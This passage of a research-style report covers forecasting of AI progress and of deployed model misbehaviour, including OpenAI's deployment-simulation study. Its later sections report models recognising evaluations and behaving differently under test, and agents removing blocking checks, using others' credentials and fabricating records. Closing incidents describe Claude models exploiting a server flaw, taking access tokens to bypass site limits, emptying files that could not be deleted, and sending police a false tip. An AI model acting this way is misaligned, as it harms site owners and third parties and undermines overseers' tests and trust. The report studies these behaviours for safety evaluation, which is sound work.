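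Partial evidence gives numbers in between. Suppose someone rolls the second die out of sight, and a witness reports an even number. There is a 70 percent chance that the witness saw the die clearly, and otherwise the report is worthless. This evidence gives a weight of 0.7 to "2, 4 or 6" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted.

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The number is even | 0.7 | 1 |
| The number is odd | 0 | 0.3 |
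| The number is six | 0 | 1 |

An analyst might assign 0.01 to evidence that an AI catastrophe will happen and 0.6 to evidence that it won't, and leave 0.39 unassigned to either. Belief in a catastrophe would then be 1 percent, and its plausibility, which includes the unassigned 0.39, would be 40 percent. A reader could tell from the gap between the two that the analyst knows little, which would not be clear from a single estimate of 5 percent.

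Belief and plausibility are no easier to check than a single probability. Both come from judgement, and an analyst who wants to avoid being wrong can always report a wider gap between them. The standard rule for combining several people's evidence also assumes that their sources are independent, which they often aren't. For the $1 billion safety rule, a belief of 1 percent would justify the cost, since even the lower number is above the 0.2 percent threshold. A belief of 0.05 percent with a plausibility of 40 percent would leave the decision open, and the government would have to decide how much it would pay for protection against a danger that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out.

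## Forecasts of AI evaluation results, scored after the fact

Anyone who forecasts a test score learns the result within months or a few years. Since 2022, several groups have forecast AI results and then published how accurate their forecasts were. Most groups underestimated progress.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants disagreed widely about extinction, also included questions that could be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in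 July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
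| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, but they were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

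Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about AI and still have a good overall score.

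### A virology test

In another study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if a language model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test.

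The median respondent didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

The 0.3 percent estimate depended on the forecast that failed. Someone who puts the overall probability at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if a model passes, can give passing a probability of at most 20 percent, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent. This limit is only approximate here, since both figures are medians. The conditional estimate assumed that the test took place in early 2026, so the experts' estimates implied that a pass by then was unlikely.

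Taken literally, their answers mean that the estimate should now be 1.5 percent. But an expert who had thought the test almost impossible for a model might reasonably decide, after o3 passed, that the test measures less than they had believed. The 1.5 percent estimate is also practically impossible to check, since by the rule of three, rejecting it with 95 percent confidence would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

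The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Like the 1.5 percent estimate, these figures have not been tested.

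### A better year for forecasters

Not every group underestimated AI. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about what would happen by the end of the year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

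| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if the starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced around that time. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose.

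The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They also overestimated public concern about technology. Epoch AI suggests that such effects are harder to forecast because there is less good data to extrapolate, and there is even less for AI incidents.

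### The misses of 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scores forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including some he made as a member of LEAP, the expert panel described earlier.

| Quantity | Whose forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
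| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's revenue forecast may also turn out too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

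The most dramatic miss was in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would achieve this was about 2054.

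LEAP's forecast looks better at first. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year from 2026, it would be about 6 percent a year. A forecast can be right about whether something will happen and still be badly wrong about when, and the timing matters a great deal to someone who has to prepare safeguards.

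Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up after 2024, nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that equal amounts of progress don't add equal numbers of percentage points. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

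Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the scale used to extend the trend. Measured as odds, scores rose from 1:49 to about 0.69:1 in 2025, a 34-fold increase. Nine more months at that pace would give a score of 91 percent, close to the actual 94 percent, while adding percentage points at the 2025 rate would give 70 percent. The starting point matters even more. If the trend starts at o3's 24 percent instead of the earlier 2 percent, the odds calculation gives only 55 percent. The advice to "extend the current trend" therefore allows very different forecasts, and it is easy to pick the right trend once the result is known.

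### One failure or many

Misses on different benchmarks may have a common cause, just as an expert's errors on several test questions about one model may. If the results of the tournament's four AI questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would mean that their view of AI was hopeless. If the same burst of progress led to all four results, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43. That would be a bad miss, but one that reasonable forecasters sometimes make.

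The comparison with the experts also changes. The experts gave the four results 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did if the questions are independent, but the ratio could be as low as about 4 if the results share one cause. In that case, the four benchmarks amount to well under four independent tests, and counting them separately exaggerates both how wrong the superforecasters were and how much better the experts did.

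Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. A good argument for their view is that forecast errors can share a common cause. If the pace of AI progress is uncertain, even perfectly calibrated forecasters will find nearly all their forecasts too low in a fast year and too high in a slow one. The probability of three years in a row being faster than the median forecast is 1 in 8, which is too high to call such a run an anomaly.

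This explains the direction of the misses better than their size. The tournament's superforecasters gave each of the four results an average probability of about 10 percent. Four years later, with much more evidence of fast progress, top forecasters gave the Millennium Problem 5 percent. If the two surprises were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing both. That calculation is unfair to forecasters, though, because both examples are well known for being misses. The record should also include the 2025 survey, whose benchmark forecasts need no special explanation.

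Those forecasts also show that better predictions were possible. Around the start of 2025, the survey's median forecast was that FrontierMath scores would reach 40 percent within a year. In August or later, Todd, more optimistic than most of LEAP, forecast 32 percent for a year after that. Some forecasters apparently gave too little weight to a trend that others were already using, so the error looks more like a common habit than a lack of available information.

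A forecaster can start from the recent trend, consider what would happen if it sped up or slowed down, and make the range wide enough to include both outcomes. Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would be a crude remedy, and it would have made the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified worse.

### Language models as forecasters

If people underestimate AI progress, language models might forecast it better. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models' forecasts with superforecasters' on events of all kinds. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

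The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the market questions. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute acknowledges that the margins of error are wide. It also warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time.

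Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, rejected the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. Its most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices, which forecasters on ForecastBench can see for each market question. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

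In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying the displayed market price. On the benchmark's index, always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the 527 tests, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Both were significantly better than the price when tested on their own, which is fair because other people had already singled them out.

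Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always forecasting 50 percent. A good score on these questions can therefore depend heavily on having someone else's forecast to start from. Forecasters usually have no market price to start from when they predict how often a new model will deceive its users.

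The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten of its best human forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. The bots can't see the human forecasts. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In summer 2026 the bots scored −0.26, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

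The best individual humans were still ahead, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer. Pooling helped the bots, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten bots, because most of the additional bots were weaker. Weak forecasters lower the accuracy of an equal-weight pool, just as poor indicators do in an equal-weight composite, but here past scores showed which bots to leave out.

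Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with one of the competing AI companies, had already warned that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The evidence suggests that the best AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters at short-term questions on ordinary events.

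### Does ordinary skill carry over to AI progress?

The evidence so far is discouraging. Top AI forecasters and top human forecasters both made the mistake of forecasting 5 percent for the Millennium Problem, despite their skill at ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched the experts overall but gave much lower probabilities to the AI results.

One likely reason is that good forecasters lean towards no change, because elections, prices and wars usually change less in a few months than the news suggests. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". In AI, however, the status quo has been rapid improvement, so a forecaster who assumes that next year's scores will resemble this year's is betting against the trend. Following the trend means assuming that the rate of improvement will stay the same.

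A habit of predicting fast progress isn't proof of skill either. The leaders of AI companies do well in Todd's review, but they tend to predict fast progress whatever the evidence, and anyone who does that will look accurate while progress is fast. There is a little evidence for this in the 2025 survey, where respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 results than those who expected it later.

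Forecasting skill may not carry over between kinds of question either. Alexander reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. This matters for projects such as AIRO, which uses language models to estimate how the risk of catastrophe would change with AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was also nearly unrelated to their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores don't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

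Scores on ordinary questions still help identify careless or overconfident forecasters. But finding out who can forecast AI requires scoring forecasts about AI separately, over several generations of models.

### Predicting a score from a description

The forecasts above mostly concern how future models will do on an existing test. Someone designing a new test often has to predict how an existing model will do on a test that doesn't exist yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can predict a score from only a description of the test.

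The EVALCAST collection contains 2,290 published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the data, the scoring method and how researchers had prompted the tested model, leaving out the test's name and all scores. GPT-5 and other models then predicted the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points. Always guessing the average score, which a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance, would have given an error of 23.0 points. The correlation between GPT-5's predictions and the results was 0.62. This is respectable for a forecast made without running anything, but with an average error of about 15 points, a model predicted to score 60 could easily get 45 or 75.

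Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each made 20 predictions on the same task. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average on those items. GPT-5 did better than the students. Seven students are too few to show how language models compare with experts in general, but the result suggests that the task is hard for people too.

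GPT-5 was better at ordering results. The researchers paired results from the same paper that used the same dataset, model and method but different subsets of the questions, such as an easier and a harder part of one test. GPT-5 put these pairs in the right order much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. Ordering also separated good forecasters from poor ones more clearly than average error did. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average error only 4 or 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but its accuracy on pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

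Park and colleagues also mention a related study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, in which Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of two research ideas would work better on existing benchmarks. A laboratory that can test only one of two ideas can use any predictor that picks the better one more than half the time, even if it doesn't estimate how well either will work.

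Many of the largest errors on EVALCAST have recognisable causes. Of the 100 worst accuracy predictions that Park and colleagues examined, 35 involved tasks where it was unclear how well random guessing would do, and 27 involved several dependent steps. The predictors often underestimated how errors build up. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will get five steps in a row right only 59 percent of the time, if errors are independent. Reviewers can check a forecast for mistakes like this before any result exists.

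GPT-5 might have done well because its training data included some of the results. To test this, the researchers had it predict 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web for related work, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average. On the 23 predictions in which it was most confident, the error fell to 9.3 points. Memory of published results is therefore unlikely to explain much of its success.

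These tests also make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice for other reasons. The descriptions came from finished papers, which are usually more specific than the plan for a new test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also well known by the time GPT-5 made its predictions, so the study doesn't show how well anyone could forecast a new model's score on a new test. Only 63 of the 2025 results came from safety benchmarks, and GPT-5's average error on those was 15.8 points. That error is far too large for a developer who needs to know whether a model will deceive users in 2 percent of cases or in 10 percent.

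## Predictions of model behaviour, checked after release

Even with a perfect forecast of a safety test score, a developer would not know how often a model will misbehave in real use. Test prompts differ from what users type, tests cover only the failures that their designers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

### Prompts, coverage and format

Developers often test models on prompts they chose for being difficult. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7 percent of the hate prompts, while Williams and colleagues counted such content in only 39 of every 100,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies. This gap is expected with hard prompts, and a forecaster could correct for it if the two rates rose and fell together, but sometimes they don't. All four models from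 GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts. Their rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, although the earlier figures are based on very few cases.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common such requests are. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of requests of each of two kinds. If the first kind makes up 1 in 100 messages and the second 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures per 100,000 messages is 50 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This calculation assumes that the test prompts are about as hard as real requests of the same kind, which is false for Challenging Prompts because they are deliberately harder.

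Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for predefined risks. Just two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. Of the 210, 79 percent rely on pass or fail rates, which count mild and dangerous failures the same.

The format of a question can change the score as well. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Removing the list raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to measurement rather than a change in the models' safety.

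Products also wrap models in *scaffolds*, software that may split a task among several calls to the model. One such scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. Its effect on sycophancy scores ranged from a loss of 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a gain of 18.8 for Llama 4, so no fixed correction could turn both models' test scores into good forecasts. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single safety score combining the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that such a score can't support decisions about release.

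### Models that recognise tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

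A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states to try to tell whether suspicion affected its behaviour. In 43 percent of transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the forum writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

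Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respect warnings, comparing a safety test with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Most people worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is grading them.

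The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched the tests to real situations only approximately. Still, the result shows that a forecaster can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

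### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids invented prompts by replaying real conversations. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the population of a town. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that question, discards GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. An invented search result in the new answer would count as one case of lying about tools. The full procedure has five steps:

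1. Draw a random sample of users' messages to the old model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions label each kind of misbehaviour, and record the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

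The messages are a random sample of real use, so the share of bad replies is the forecast, with no need to convert a test score into a rate.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, and include remarks by the model that it is in a test. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them, from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, provided the outcomes for that model. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

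The team publicly registered three hypotheses before seeing GPT-5.4's results. They expected the simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than GPT-5.2's rates did, and better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Newer models may recognise more tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that a model can recognise even a replayed conversation if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

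### Direction and correlation

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare it with Challenging Prompts for nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

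The two methods gave different answers in only five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five were about extremism, where Challenging Prompts produced zero failures every time and so couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Forecasters also don't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 14 with smaller changes, both did about as well as a coin toss.

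Across the 20 categories and three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from the wide differences between categories. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and mentioned being in a test in about 2, so any forecast that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

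### The old model's rate as a rival

The table shows three of the simulation's better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of its worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
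| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the last three rows, the simulation predicted that the behaviour would be less common than in GPT-5.2, but it was more common. The simulation's largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, while the largest error from reusing the old rates was about 5-fold, for extremism.

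The simulation was closer than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The registered score gives more weight to common behaviours, and the simulation lost more on invented facts alone than it gained on lying about tools.

The result also depends on whether one scores the forecasts of 6 March or those of 20 April, which came from an improved simulation. The team later found errors in some of the figures they had used for comparison. A small *p*-value means the simulation's advantage would be surprising if neither method were better.

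| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | worse (*p* = 0.64) | better (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after improvements | better (*p* = 0.20) | better (*p* = 0.006) |
| After correcting the errors | worse (*p* = 0.66) | better (*p* = 0.047) |

The only forecasts that the team completed before release therefore have no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. One of the later corrections changed GPT-5.2's rate of inventing facts from the registered 74 per 100,000 to 267.7. The mistake had made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and don't treat the final advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed.

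The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly a selection effect, because the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast wherever the rate changed a lot. But a developer can't simply reuse old rates, because a release decision needs to take the changes into account.

One possible compromise is to keep the old rate unless the simulated rate changes substantially. Williams and colleagues report simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in nine harmful-content categories. In four of these, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, and each time the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. Nobody registered this rule in advance, so it needs testing on another release.

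### Where the errors came from

A forecast from old conversations can fail because users have changed what they ask, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was released, then had it regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The requests were the same, so any difference from the original replies had to come from the simulated environment or from chance.

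Suppose a behaviour has a real rate of 100 per 100,000. The new model shows it at a rate of 50 when replaying its own conversations and 60 when replaying the old model's. The environment has halved the rate, and the older requests have raised it by a factor of 1.2. The forecast of 60 is therefore 40 percent too low. The environment alone would have made it 50 percent too low, but the older requests partly offset that error.

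For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. A software cause is encouraging because a company can fix its software but can't control what users ask. Forecasts for the next release can test whether the fix improves accuracy.

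Developers can look for this kind of error before release by having the old model replay its own conversations, since they already know its real rates. For example, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56.0 of every 100,000 replies in real use, but 37.6 in simulation. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 against a real rate of 63.4.

Changes in traffic still matter. Rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a sample covering several months. The evidence for this is weak because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months.

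### Rare failures

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

Developers could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose they can identify 1 percent of conversations that account for 90 percent of these failures. A million conversations drawn from that group would contain about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in an ordinary sample of the same size. They would then multiply the group's failure rate by 0.01 to get its contribution to the overall rate. The method depends on identifying the risky conversations in advance, which is hard for a failure nobody has seen.

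The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. In their check after release, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as they had predicted. But the only evidence that the search works is that, when applied in hindsight to simulated conversations, it found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1.

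OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for failures. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such a search can show what a model is capable of doing, but not how often it will do it, because the agents look for the worst cases.

### Long tasks, new uses and outside forecasters

Regenerating one reply is enough for many chats, but a programming agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result affects what it does next. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that developers are trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in a test based on about 120,000 programming sessions by its employees. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of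 past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

To test how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers had a model based on GPT-5.4 compare them with real sessions and try to pick out the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50 percent. However, the simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the model may be poor at spotting its own mistakes. Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast the misbehaviour of the next model, GPT-5.5, but their paper doesn't compare those forecasts with how GPT-5.5 actually behaved.

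Old conversations also can't contain uses that begin only after release. If a new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one couldn't, no past user will have asked for that. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a jump in what a model can do.

Outside researchers don't have companies' private conversations, so the team also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When comparing two models, the method correctly predicted which would behave better 63.9 percent of the time. An outsider could use WildChat to find large differences between models, but not to verify that a company's rate is right to within a factor of two.

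### Claude on real websites

Harm can also occur before release, while a company is testing a model or using it internally. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three incidents. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's map and used them to query the server directly. In a separate case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia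 police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. There had been warnings of this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* described a test in which a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to delete some files but forgot to provide the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead. Anthropic also noted in its safety report on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

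*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. The rate could be much higher among outputs where the model met a restriction. If it met one in 1 output in 1,000 and circumvented it 5 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 0.005 percent. The 5 percent would be the better starting point for a forecaster planning tests full of broken tools and blocked pages.

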